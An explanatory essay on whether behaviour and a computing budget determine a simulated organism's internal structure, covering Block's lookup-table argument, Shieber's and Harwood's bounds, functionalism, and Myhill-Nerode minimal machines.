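# How Far Behaviour and Computing Budget Fix the Internal Structure of a Simulated Organism

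## The question and its terms: behaviour, computing budget and internal structure

A simulated organism is a program that takes the inputs an animal or person would receive and produces the outputs that the animal or person would produce. Computer science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind have all worked on parts of the question of how much an observer can learn about such a program's internal structure from its behaviour.

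The question is how different two systems can be inside if they behave alike and keep within the same limit on computation. The answer matters most for programs that imitate a particular person. If only one internal structure could produce the person's behaviour within that limit, and the person's brain also kept within it, a good enough imitator within the limit would have to contain the person's own patterns of organisation and activity. If many structures could produce the behaviour, an imitator might give every answer the person would give without sharing any of the patterns behind those answers.

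### Behavioural equivalence and the interface

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs to the same inputs. Most systems of interest have memory, so the comparison must cover input histories, meaning everything a system has received up to a given moment. Where chance plays a part, as it does in people, equivalent systems must give each output with the same probability.

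The equivalence is complete if it holds for every possible input history, including those nobody will ever supply, and merely tested if it holds on the inputs somebody has tried. The behavioural approach in control theory uses a version of the complete notion. As *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) explains, this approach defines a system's behaviour as the whole set of input and output signals the system admits, and counts two systems with the same set as equivalent even if their internal representations differ.

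Testing rarely covers every possible input. For two programs that multiply whole numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs to test, and a tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need more than three thousand years to finish. Until then, the programs might still disagree on an untested pair.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes a measure for the tested kind of equivalence, meant for AI "personality clones" of particular people. A judge compares the person with the clone and says which is which. The judge's advantage is the absolute value of twice the accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for a judge who is right half the time, 0.5 for one who is right three times in four, and 1 for one who is always right. A judge who is always wrong also scores 1, since that judge can evidently tell the two apart. The clone's indiscernibility is one minus the advantage.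 It depends on the judge and the procedure as well as the clone, because a stranger with ten questions and a spouse with ten thousand may reach different verdicts on the same program. Brunet also distinguishes fidelity to one person from general human-likeness, and passing for human in a short chat is evidence only of the second.

Some theorists include the observer's limits in their definition of equivalence. In *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026), two histories are equivalent when no observer with a given amount of memory and a given number of steps can tell them apart.

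Whether two systems behave the same depends on the interface, meaning the inputs and outputs through which somebody compares them. Suppose a program writes to a woman's friends in her place. If the friends see only the text, the two might count as equivalent. If they can also see how long each reply takes, a program that answers a hard question as fast as an easy one does not match her, even if every word is right. If the interface includes bodily movement, the program also needs a real or simulated body with her gait and gestures. Brain activity differs from these because it lies inside the system. An imitator that matched recordings from each region of her brain would have to share a good deal of the structure that text does not determine, and one that matched every cell and connection would share nearly all of it. "Same behaviour" would then mean "same internal structure", so the question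 of how far behaviour fixes structure has content only for interfaces that leave out most of what is inside.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defines this choice formally. The theorist picks a set of readouts and a set of interventions, and treats two states of a system as the same if every intervention produces the same readouts from both. Ordinary behaviour is the special case in which the only readout is the external output and the only interventions are ordinary inputs.

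### The computational budget

A computational budget is a limit on a resource, so "the same amount of computation" has a definite meaning only once we specify the resource. The resource could be running time (the number of steps a system takes), memory (the amount it can store at once), program length (the size of its instructions), number of states (how many different total conditions it can be in) or number of components (how many parts it has, such as logic gates or neurons).

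A limit on one part of a computing budget often leaves another part unrestricted. A one-line program can count to a trillion, so a tight limit on program length still allows a very long running time. Running time can also be traded for components. An engineer who needs eight additions can build eight adding circuits and use each once, or build one and use it eight times.

A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states (Stoica, 2023, *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*), so ten bits give 1,024 states and twenty give more than a million. Stoica also lists some tiny universal Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a universal one can simulate any other. Two of the listed machines use two symbols and have heads with 18 and 15 internal conditions, while a third uses nine symbols and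 has 3 conditions. Limiting the head alone therefore restricts very little, since the tape can hold the rest. The word "state" has to cover everything in a system's present condition that affects what it will do next, including the tape.

Budgets also differ in how they grow with the size of the task, *n*. A polynomial budget grows as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², while an exponential budget is multiplied by a fixed factor each time *n* increases by one, as in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The difference is small for small tasks. At *n* = 3, *n*² is 9 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 8, but at *n* = 30, *n*² is 900 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is over a billion. At *n* = 100, a machine that takes a billion steps a second would finish *n*² steps in a hundredth of a millisecond but would need about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A polynomial budget therefore excludes exponential methods once the task is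 moderately large, and a faster computer only slightly increases the size of task those methods can handle.

### Levels at which systems differ

Internal structure is how a system produces its behaviour, and there are four levels at which two systems can differ.

The most obvious difference between systems that run the same procedure is what they are made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess consciousness in AI, gives the example of a sorting procedure that can run as Python code on a MacBook or as C++ on a PC, or be carried out by a person with a stack of index cards.

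Parameters are the numerical settings within a fixed design, and different settings can produce the same output. For example, a two-stage amplifier that doubles a signal and then triples it gives the same output as one that multiplies it by six and then by one.

The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output. Emergent structure, finally, consists of patterns in the joint activity of many parts that no single part contains. For example, two sheets of nerve cells could drive a muscle equally hard. In one sheet, neighbouring cells fire in turn, creating a travelling wave that nobody could find by examining one cell. In the other, the cells fire at scattered moments, so there is no wave, although the total activity is the same.

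Chandaria and colleagues start from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description, which are what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. They treat each level as a grouping of the more detailed one below it, so all the implementations that run one algorithm form a group, as do all the algorithms that compute one function. Fixing the implementation therefore fixes the algorithm, and fixing the algorithm fixes the input-output behaviour. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The reverse does not hold, because each group can have many members. The question is then how many algorithms and implementations can produce one behaviour, and how many of them a given computing budget rules out. Parameters and emergent structure don't clearly belong to any one of Marr's levels. Changing the parameters may keep the same algorithm or produce a different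 one.

### Two ways to sort eight numbers

Different sorting algorithms can produce the same output from the same input through different steps. A reader can check this by hand with the numbers 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4.

Merge sort puts neighbouring pairs in order, then merges these ordered runs into longer ones by repeatedly comparing their front numbers and taking the smaller. Heapsort first arranges the numbers as a heap, a branching order in which no number is smaller than the ones directly below it, so the largest is on top. It then swaps the top number to the end of the row, repairs the heap among the remaining numbers, and repeats.

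| Stage | Merge sort | Heapsort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 2 8 1 7 3 6 4 | 5 2 8 1 7 3 6 4 |
| Early | 2 5 1 8 3 7 4 6 (pairs in order) | 8 7 6 4 2 3 5 1 (heap complete) |
| Later | 1 2 5 8 3 4 6 7 (fours in order) | 5 4 3 1 2 6 7 8 (three largest in place) |
| End | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

On this input merge sort makes 17 comparisons and heapsort makes 24, but for both algorithms the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*. Merge sort works in rounds of fewer than *n* comparisons each, and the number of rounds is the number of times *n* can be halved before reaching 1 (three for eight numbers). Heapsort removes the *n* numbers one by one and repairs the heap after each removal. Each repair goes down at most about as many levels as merge sort has rounds, with at most two comparisons per level. For a million numbers, merge sort makes something like 20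 million comparisons and heapsort up to about twice that.

Merge sort and heapsort produce identical outputs when they sort plain numbers, but their outputs can differ when the numbers have names attached. If a list sorted by age holds two people aged 40, merge sort in its usual form keeps them in their original order, while heapsort may swap them. Whether a computing budget distinguishes the two algorithms depends on which resource it limits. Textbook merge sort copies its numbers into a second array as long as the first, whereas heapsort works inside the original array with a few spare cells. A limit on how fast running time may grow allows both, but a strict limit on memory excludes textbook merge sort.

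*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* states that if one algorithm can produce a given behaviour, then indefinitely many can, and evidence about inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between them. On its own, this result is weaker than it sounds, because many of those algorithms differ only by useless steps. A program might add 1 and subtract 1 before every step, for example, but a tight limit on running time would rule it out. Merge sort and heapsort are a better example of different algorithms with the same behaviour, since heapsort uses less memory, merge sort makes fewer comparisons, and neither is a padded version of the other.

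### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking what pain is. In the 1950s and 1960s a number of them held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, pointed out that this requires one physical-chemical state that is present in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thought this possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and came out almost identical. But the theory covers every mental state, so it would be false if octopuses and mammals shared even one, such as hunger, that had different physical correlates in each. Putnam considered it overwhelmingly probable that such a state exists.

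Putnam's alternative was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled such states with a machine table, which gives the probabilities of the next state and of the movements that follow for each state and set of sensory inputs. The table does not include neurons or chemistry, and it defines each state by its relations to inputs, movements and other states. Functionalism is the general view that a mental state's causal role, not its material, makes it the kind of state it is. Multiple realisability is the thesis that different physical or computational structures can produce one kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument that if many physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind cannot be identical to any one of them.

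Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument beyond the mind. Economics has laws about monetary exchange, but people have paid with wampum, dollar bills and cheques, and a physical description covering all these payments would be little more than a list. Fodor thought psychology was probably similar, with nervous systems reaching the same psychological end by many neurological means. He offered this as a serious possibility, without firm data. Whether brains work this way is still disputed.

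Putnam varies the material and holds the machine table constant, which leaves open whether two creatures that behave alike have the same table. He says similar behaviour is "at least a reason to suspect" similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Stoica draws the corresponding distinction for computers, where a computation depends neither on what the machine is made of nor on whether its internal organisation mirrors the data. Chandaria and colleagues caution that even if several materials can do a job, it does not follow that every material could.

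So a functionalist can accept that a silicon creature feels pain and still doubt it of a creature that merely behaves as if it did, because on this view pain depends on organisation, and behaviour is only evidence of that organisation. The two sorting programs show that this evidence can mislead even when it is complete and the programs' computing needs grow at a similar rate. The one narrow exception is for deterministic machines with finitely many states, where complete behaviour provably fixes the organisation of the smallest machine that can produce it.

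## A lookup table that holds a conversation

A lookup table stores an answer for each input history and retrieves that answer instead of computing it. Merge sort and heapsort both sort their numbers, whereas a table of sorted lists only retrieves a list that was stored earlier. If a table could match a person's conversation, we could learn almost nothing from the conversation alone about the processing behind it. The table would have to be enormous, however, and most of the debate is about what follows from its size.

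### Block's machine

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would pass. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, builds a full argument on this idea.

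Block starts by giving his opponents the best behavioural definition of intelligence he can find: intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Any" means that the result doesn't depend on how clever the judge's questions are, and "capacity" means that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. The definition also avoids a familiar objection to behaviourism, that somebody could act out pain perfectly without feeling it, because it is much harder to see how anyone could act out intelligence perfectly without having it.

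Block then describes a machine that does this. People can type only so much in an hour, using a limited set of characters, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists all those in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. In a variant, the programmers arrange everything as a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might type and a branch for each possible response to that reply.

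This machine replies sensibly to everything, so the definition counts it as intelligent, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

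Psychologism allows intelligent beings to work differently from us. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology is very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, the kind in his machine, cannot produce intelligent behaviour. The machine lacks "richness" of processing, which he suggests may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more but argues that he doesn't need to, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that implied paper clips were alive.

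Block uses a chess example to answer the complaint that he has simply redefined "intelligent". Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

The argument extends beyond typing to sight and movement. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like cameras, with each picture a grid of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a movement for each sequence.

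The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that if the judge can see how long each reply takes, the table must store the timing as well as the words. The judges must also not compare transcripts, because the table gives the same reply whenever two judges type the same things.

### How the table grows

Suppose the judge can choose from only ten remarks at each turn. The table needs 10 replies for the first turn and 100 for the second, since a good reply may depend on both remarks. It needs 10<sup>20</sup> for the twentieth. Each extra turn multiplies the number by ten, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

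In McDermott's more realistic case, the judge may type up to 500 characters at a time, using the 95 printable characters on a keyboard. That allows about 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> possible remarks. Most of these are gibberish, so he restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, which leaves roughly 10<sup>367</sup>. Fifty exchanges then give (10<sup>367</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>18,350</sup> (McDermott prints the smaller figure of 10<sup>17,500</sup>). He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is the smallest meaningful distance in current physics), so even the replies to the judge's first remark would not fit.

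A limit on program length or on the total number of components would exclude the table. A limit on running time alone would allow it, because the machine follows one branch of the tree per remark and so finds each reply in few steps. A limit on working memory might allow it too. McDermott notes that the machine could track its place in the tree with a few kilobytes, although the fixed machinery that turns each place into the next would still be astronomically large.

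*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that the possibility of a lookup table changes what philosophers should ask. Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people never need to exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table covering every exchange up to that length is finite, so a computer can in principle follow it and pass the Turing test. A sceptic therefore has to claim that every program that passes needs an astronomical amount of time, memory or program length, rather than that no program can pass. Aaronson found no compelling evidence for this claim and saw little hope of proving it. Language models now hold long conversations and are vastly smaller than any such table, which counts against the claim for conversations of ordinary length.

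An obvious objection is that complexity theory studies how the computing resources needed for a task grow as inputs get longer without limit, whereas human conversations end. Aaronson gives two answers. First, the test is defined by human beings, whose capacity for conversation is finite, so it is unclear whether a test of unlimited length makes sense. Second, to the extent that it does, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass grow polynomially or exponentially with length. The second answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a task whose requirements grow exponentially can still need few resources when inputs are short. For a real conversation, the case against the table has to rest on actual numbers such as McDermott's.

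Size also matters to the dispute over whether programs can understand. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the Turing test by manipulating symbols without understanding anything. Some critics replied that this sounds plausible only if we picture something like a giant table, and that a compact program would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson observes that, if these critics are right, two programs that behave identically could differ in whether they are conscious because one is exponentially larger. He finds the idea interesting but does not endorse it.

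### How short a test can exclude a table

Block considered the objection from size himself. According to Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Block was willing to amend the definition of intelligence to require sensible replies to be produced without an exponential explosion. But he pointed out that this condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. He also held that a Turing test could not check the condition, but Shieber argues that it can.

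His model is the interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a questioner asks random questions until only a tiny, calculable chance of error remains. Suppose a man claims he can taste the difference between two colas. The questioner secretly tosses a coin to decide which to pour, then asks him to name it. If he can't tell them apart, he has a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

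Shieber applies this reasoning to conversation. The questioner draws *k* sequences of remarks at random from all possible sequences, and the program gives sensible replies to at least three-quarters of them. A program that could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences would have a probability below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup> of doing this well. This bound is about one in 500 for 100 sequences and one in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A fairly small sample therefore gives strong evidence about how the program would handle sequences that were not tested.

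A table that can handle half of all possible sequences has to store that half. Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold to find the sequence length at which this becomes physically impossible. He allows one bit for each cube with sides of 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, takes a generous figure for the volume of the universe and rounds the result up to 10<sup>200</sup> bits. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> plausible texts of *n* characters. (McDermott's count is higher because it includes any string of common words, whether or not it makes sense.) At about 670 characters, or 140 words, plausible texts outnumber the bits the universe could hold. People speak that much in less than a minute. Even if the universe held 10<sup>1,200</sup> bits, the critical length would be only about 4,000 characters, still less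 than five minutes of talk.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that physicists now have reasons to think a region can hold only a limited amount of information, whether or not matter is infinitely divisible. He accepts that the table is still logically possible. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that everything that passes the test is intelligent.

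The probabilities depend on the questions being random, but human judges do not choose evenly among all possible remarks. Shieber offers the interactive proof as an analogy, not as a formal result about the Turing test. The practical point still holds as long as the table's builder cannot predict what the judge will ask. A builder who knew the questions in advance would need only a very small table.

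### A bound on program length

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, derives a limit that holds even if the builder knows every question. Suppose a sealed box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. A short program of fixed length can do this for any number of strings, but a table must store at least the tested inputs and their outputs, so it grows with each new string tested. If we know the length of the program in the box, enough correct answers will therefore show that it cannot be a table.

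To make the bound safe, Harwood allows the table to be compressed as far as possible. A table that covers *k* tests has 2*k* entries, *k* inputs and *k* outputs. The program may replace each entry with a shorter codeword of 0s and 1s, as long as it can still detect where one codeword ends and the next begins. Any such code satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which means that the values of 2<sup>−*l*</sup> for all the different codewords, where *l* is a codeword's length in bits, add up to at most 1. Shorter codewords use more of this limit. A one-bit codeword uses half of it, and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth.

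If all the inputs and outputs are different, the table needs 2*k* different codewords. When they all have the same length *l*, the inequality becomes

2*k* × 2<sup>−*l*</sup> ≤ 1, and so *l* ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(2*k*).

Making some codewords shorter than others does not help. Shortening one codeword by a bit uses up an extra 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, while lengthening another by a bit frees only half as much, so two codewords have to grow for each one that shrinks. The whole table therefore takes up at least

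2*k* log<sub>2</sub>(2*k*) bits.

For example, four tests give eight entries of three bits each, or 24 bits. The bound excludes the program that searches and decodes the table, so a real table would take up more space.

If a program of one million bits passes about 31,400 tests, it is not a pure table. A table covering those tests would need 62,800 entries of just under 16 bits each, which comes to slightly more than a million bits.

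Repeated entries make the table smaller because frequent entries get shorter codewords. An entry that appears *n* times needs a codeword of only log<sub>2</sub>(2*k*/*n*) bits. Harwood therefore advises testers to choose inputs that should produce many different outputs.

Unlike Shieber's probabilistic argument, Harwood's bound is certain, but it requires far more testing. Aaronson puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 10<sup>14</sup>. If an imitator of a person had ten bits for each connection, or 10<sup>15</sup> bits in all, a tester would need about 10<sup>13</sup> tests to exclude a table by Harwood's method. At one test a second, that would take more than 300,000 years. Shieber's questioner needs only a few hundred conversations, because the answers to randomly chosen questions are evidence of how the program would answer the others. Harwood counts only the answers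 the program has given.

### Tables combined with calculation

Harwood's bound depends on what counts as a table. His definition requires the program to store a representation of every input as well as every output. But if the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, a program can store only the outputs, in order, and use each input as a position in the list. If all the outputs are different, the list needs *k* log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so ruling one out in a million-bit program takes about 62,700 tests, about twice as many as before. If the outputs are yes or no, the list needs only one bit for each, and ruling it out takes about a million tests. A reader of Harwood's post raised a similar problem about programs that scramble the input before looking it up. Harwood agreed that the number of different outputs is what matters for excluding tables from every part of a program.

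Many programs are hybrids that calculate something and then look something up. To square the last digit of a whole number, for example, a program could calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. This program has a fixed length and works for every whole number, so no amount of testing would exclude it. Harwood counts it as really computing the function, since finding the last digit captures something true about the function as a whole. A critic replied that nearly all real programs mix tables with calculation, and that knowing which algorithm a program uses helps much more in predicting what it will do than knowing whether it is a table. Harwood largely agreed.

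The bound does not identify which of the remaining algorithms the program uses. Merge sort and heapsort would both satisfy it, and so would a program that tries every possible answer until it finds a correct one. The bound also does not show that the program would be right on untested inputs. Harwood himself calls the result very weak. A stronger result for machines with only a few states is a theorem on when a rule with a little memory outperforms any table.

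Hybrids are also the most likely way to bring Block's machine down to a possible size. Block suggested combining a few trees with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a short 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning them into questions. In McDermott's example of such a trick, the program stores the judge's name in a labelled slot. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the program can use one branch for all names, whereas the pure tree needs a separate branch for each.

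McDermott thinks that a few tricks of this kind would barely reduce a number like 10<sup>18,350</sup>, and that a programmer who added enough of them would be doing ordinary research on language and reasoning. That seems right, and it weakens Block's example. A slot that stores the judge's name for use in any later sentence is a simple form of memory. The more of the table a programmer replaces in this way, the less obvious it is that the result has the intelligence of a toaster. How much the programmer must replace before the result counts as intelligent is an open question. The same question applies to language models, which some researchers describe as large collections of tables.

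### Where the entries come from

Block's verdict relies on people having written the replies. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because an intelligent person is at the other end. Unlike that person, the programmers never hear the questions, because they finish their work before the judge begins.

McDermott doubts that this difference matters. He imagines an actor who answers the judge live in the character of Aunt Bertha, which would obviously be cheating. He then imagines about 10<sup>367</sup> actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible next remark, so that the judge hears whichever recording fits. Then the actors work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree before the conversation starts. He finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. Block could answer that this happens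 in the last case, the only one in which nothing the judge types ever reaches them. Both agree that the intelligence on display belongs to the people who wrote the table. McDermott infers that entering such a table in the test is as unfair as entering a hidden person.

The entries could also come from a program. McDermott assumes that a computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind is possible, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experience. The model repeatedly reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs and replies. Optimising compilers routinely rewrite programs to make them faster without changing what they do, partly by doing calculations in advance. McDermott proves that a series of such rewrites would turn the model into Block's table.

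The first rewriting replaces the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every possible remark. Within a branch, the remark and the model's beliefs are fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply and the updated beliefs and store the results. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour runs out. It also makes any random choices in advance. The finished program has no store of beliefs. All that remains of the model's memory that the judge is called Pradeep is the word "Pradeep" in the right places on a vast number of branches.

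McDermott asks at which step the intelligence disappears. Every version gives the same replies, and he sees no step where it plausibly would. He thinks people dismiss the table because they picture a clerk looking things up, when they should consider the table as a whole. He concludes only that if the model has mental states, nobody can rule out that the table has them too.

The absence of an obvious dividing line is weak evidence, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The rewritings preserve the program's replies but not the way it arrives at them, which is what Block claims matters. The compiler also has to carry out the model's calculations for each branch to find out what the model would reply. If those calculations amount to thinking, the thinking took place while the compiler was building the table, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott himself disqualified a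 table written by actors for this reason.

His other argument does not depend on the compiler. A computer that modelled Aunt Bertha for an hour would almost certainly never return to an earlier state, because it would keep adding to its memory. A diagram of all the states it could pass through would therefore be a tree, like Block's. The diagram gives the reply to every possible history, but it fits both a machine that looks up its replies and one that works them out.

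## Machines with a handful of states: when behaviour fixes structure and when it does not

Many branches of a tree like Block's continue in the same way. Two branches might differ only in whether the judge opened with "Hello" or "Good morning", and give the same replies to everything the judge says afterwards. We could merge these branches without changing the machine's behaviour. If we keep merging until no two states respond identically to all later remarks, we get the minimal machine, which is the deterministic machine with the fewest states that shows this behaviour. Every other deterministic machine with the same complete behaviour also reduces to it.

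John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem behind this result in 1957. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) apply it to theories of consciousness. They propose that functionalists use the minimal machine to specify exactly what a mental state's causal role is, and they don't claim that the mathematics is new.

### States with the same future

Kanai and Ma work with a standard model called a Moore machine. It has a set of states, including a starting state. A deterministic transition rule gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and an output rule gives one output for each state.

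The future behaviour of a state *x* is a function *b<sub>x</sub>*. For any finite string of inputs *w*, *b<sub>x</sub>*(*w*) is the output the machine would give if it started in *x* and then received *w*. The empty string counts too, and gives the output of *x* itself. Two states *x* and *y* are equivalent if

*b<sub>x</sub>*(*w*) = *b<sub>y</sub>*(*w*) for every *w*.

To find the minimal machine, we drop any states that the machine can never reach from its starting state and merge the equivalent ones.

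Merging equivalent states leaves a working machine, in which each merged group has a single output and each input leads from it to a single group. The states in a group have the same output because their future behaviour agrees on the empty string. They also stay equivalent after any input. If some string distinguished two of the next states, the same string with that input in front would have distinguished the original states.

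In Kanai and Ma's example, a machine receives 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It has four states:

| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* | even |
| *b* | *a* | *d* | even |
| *c* | *d* | *a* | odd |
| *d* | *c* | *b* | odd |

We can find the equivalent states by grouping those with the same output, then splitting any group whose members go to different groups on the same input. Here the groups are *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and neither needs splitting. On a 0, *a* and *b* go to each other, so both stay in their group. On a 1, *a* goes to *c* and *b* goes to *d*, so both move to the other group. States *c* and *d* also go to the same group as each other on either input. The four states therefore reduce to two, Even and Odd. In the smaller machine, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1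 switches it.

The two machines give identical reports for the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The larger machine starts in *a* and goes through *b*, *d*, *b*, *a* and *c*. The smaller one starts in Even and goes through Even, Odd, Even, Even and Odd.

However, the two extra states let the larger machine track whether it has received an even or odd number of 0s, as well as of 1s. If it starts in *a*, it is in *b* or *d* exactly when the number of 0s is odd. This extra record never affects an output, so nobody who sees only the inputs and outputs could discover it.

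### Why there is only one minimal machine

The uniqueness theorem states that if two deterministic machines have the same complete behaviour, merging equivalent states within each gives the same machine, apart from state names. The proof builds a machine from the behaviour alone and shows that every machine with that behaviour reduces to it.

Let *B*(*u*) be the output after the input history *u*. Each history leaves a residual behaviour *B<sub>u</sub>*, which gives the output for every possible continuation *v*:

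*B<sub>u</sub>*(*v*) = *B*(*uv*),

where *uv* means *u* followed by *v*. In the parity example there are infinitely many histories but only two residual behaviours, one for histories with an even number of 1s and one for the rest.

We now build a machine whose states are the residual behaviours. It starts in the residual behaviour of the empty history, which is *B*. Input *i* takes it from *B<sub>u</sub>* to *B<sub>ui</sub>*, and its output in state *B<sub>u</sub>* is *B*(*u*). After any history *u*, the machine is in state *B<sub>u</sub>* and outputs *B*(*u*), so its behaviour is *B*.

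In any other machine with the behaviour *B*, we can match each reachable state with the residual behaviour of a history that leads there. If two histories lead to the same state, every continuation produces the same outputs after both, so they have the same residual behaviour and we can use either. The matching preserves outputs and transitions, covers every residual behaviour, and gives two states the same residual behaviour exactly when they are equivalent. Merging equivalent states therefore reduces every machine with the behaviour *B* to the one we built from *B*.

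The proof also shows that behaviour can reveal internal distinctions that no single output displays. Suppose a machine reads a binary number from left to right and reports after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by three. It has two outputs, yes and no, but it needs three states. After reading 1 or 10 (one and two in binary), it outputs no. If the next digit is 1, the numbers become 11 and 101 (three and five), so it outputs yes in the first case and no in the second. The machine must therefore have been in different states after 1 and 10, despite giving the same output. Any deterministic machine with this behaviour must store the remainder in some form.

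The theorem sets a minimum amount of internal structure for a program that imitates a person. If having once lived in Lisbon would affect a woman's behaviour in any possible future, a program that matched her complete behaviour would need different states for a past in which she lived there and one in which she did not. The theorem does not determine how the program stores this information or what else it stores.

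### What a limit on the number of states fixes

Suppose merging all of a machine's equivalent states leaves *n* states. Any machine with the same behaviour and only *n* states has none to merge, so it is already minimal. Behaviour and a budget of exactly *n* states therefore fix the whole pattern of transitions, and two such machines can differ only in the names of their states.

If a machine has even one state more than its behaviour requires, that behaviour no longer fully fixes its structure. For example, only one two-state machine reports parity, starts from an even total and can reach all its states, but eight three-state machines and 101 four-state machines meet the same conditions. Machines that differ only in the names of their states are counted as one. Kanai and Ma's machine, started in *a*, is one of the 101.

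A limit on the number of states also lets a tester establish that two machines are completely equivalent. If two machines have at most *n* states each and their behaviour differs at all, it differs within 2*n* − 2 inputs. The proof starts by grouping the states of both machines together by output. If there is only one group, the machines never differ. Otherwise, we split the groups in rounds, each taking account of one more future input. Every round adds at least one group, until a round changes nothing and the process ends. We start with at least two groups and can never have more than 2*n*, so at most 2*n* − 2 rounds change anything.

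To check whether two five-state machines with inputs 0 and 1 behave identically, a tester who can restart both needs to try only the 256 input strings of length eight. If the machines' outputs agree throughout these tests, they will agree on every input string.

The guarantee quickly becomes impractical to use as the machines grow. Ten bits of memory allow 1,024 states, so a tester might have to try every string of 2,046 inputs, and there are more than 10<sup>615</sup> of these. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough, because a larger machine could count its inputs and change its behaviour after the last test. Kanai and Ma accept that complete equivalence is an idealisation and that practical use of their construction would need approximate versions, for example ones that cover only a limited number of future steps.

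The minimal machine also does not fix what its states are made of. A four-state machine could store its states in two on-off switches, and there are 24 ways to assign the states to the switches' four settings. The assignment affects how the parts interact, and circuits for the same machine can differ even in whether they contain feedback. A nervous system might instead spread one state over the activity of thousands of cells.

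Uniqueness also depends on determinism. In a nondeterministic machine, one state and input may allow several next states, and the machine accepts an input string if at least one permitted path ends in an accepting state. Several different nondeterministic machines can accept the same strings and all have the minimum number of states.

People's behaviour probably also involves some chance, which is a separate complication. For random processes, the closest counterpart to the minimal machine comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that groups together histories that lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. Kanai and Ma explain that this grouping produces the smallest predictive model of a random process, and that the model is unique under certain assumptions.

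### Whether the minimal machine is enough for a theory of mind

Kanai and Ma argue that if functionalism is true, whatever matters for consciousness must be a property of the minimal machine. Two states with the same complete future behaviour would then be alike in every functional respect that matters for consciousness. They do not say which minimal machines are conscious, or claim that any particular organisation is enough for consciousness.

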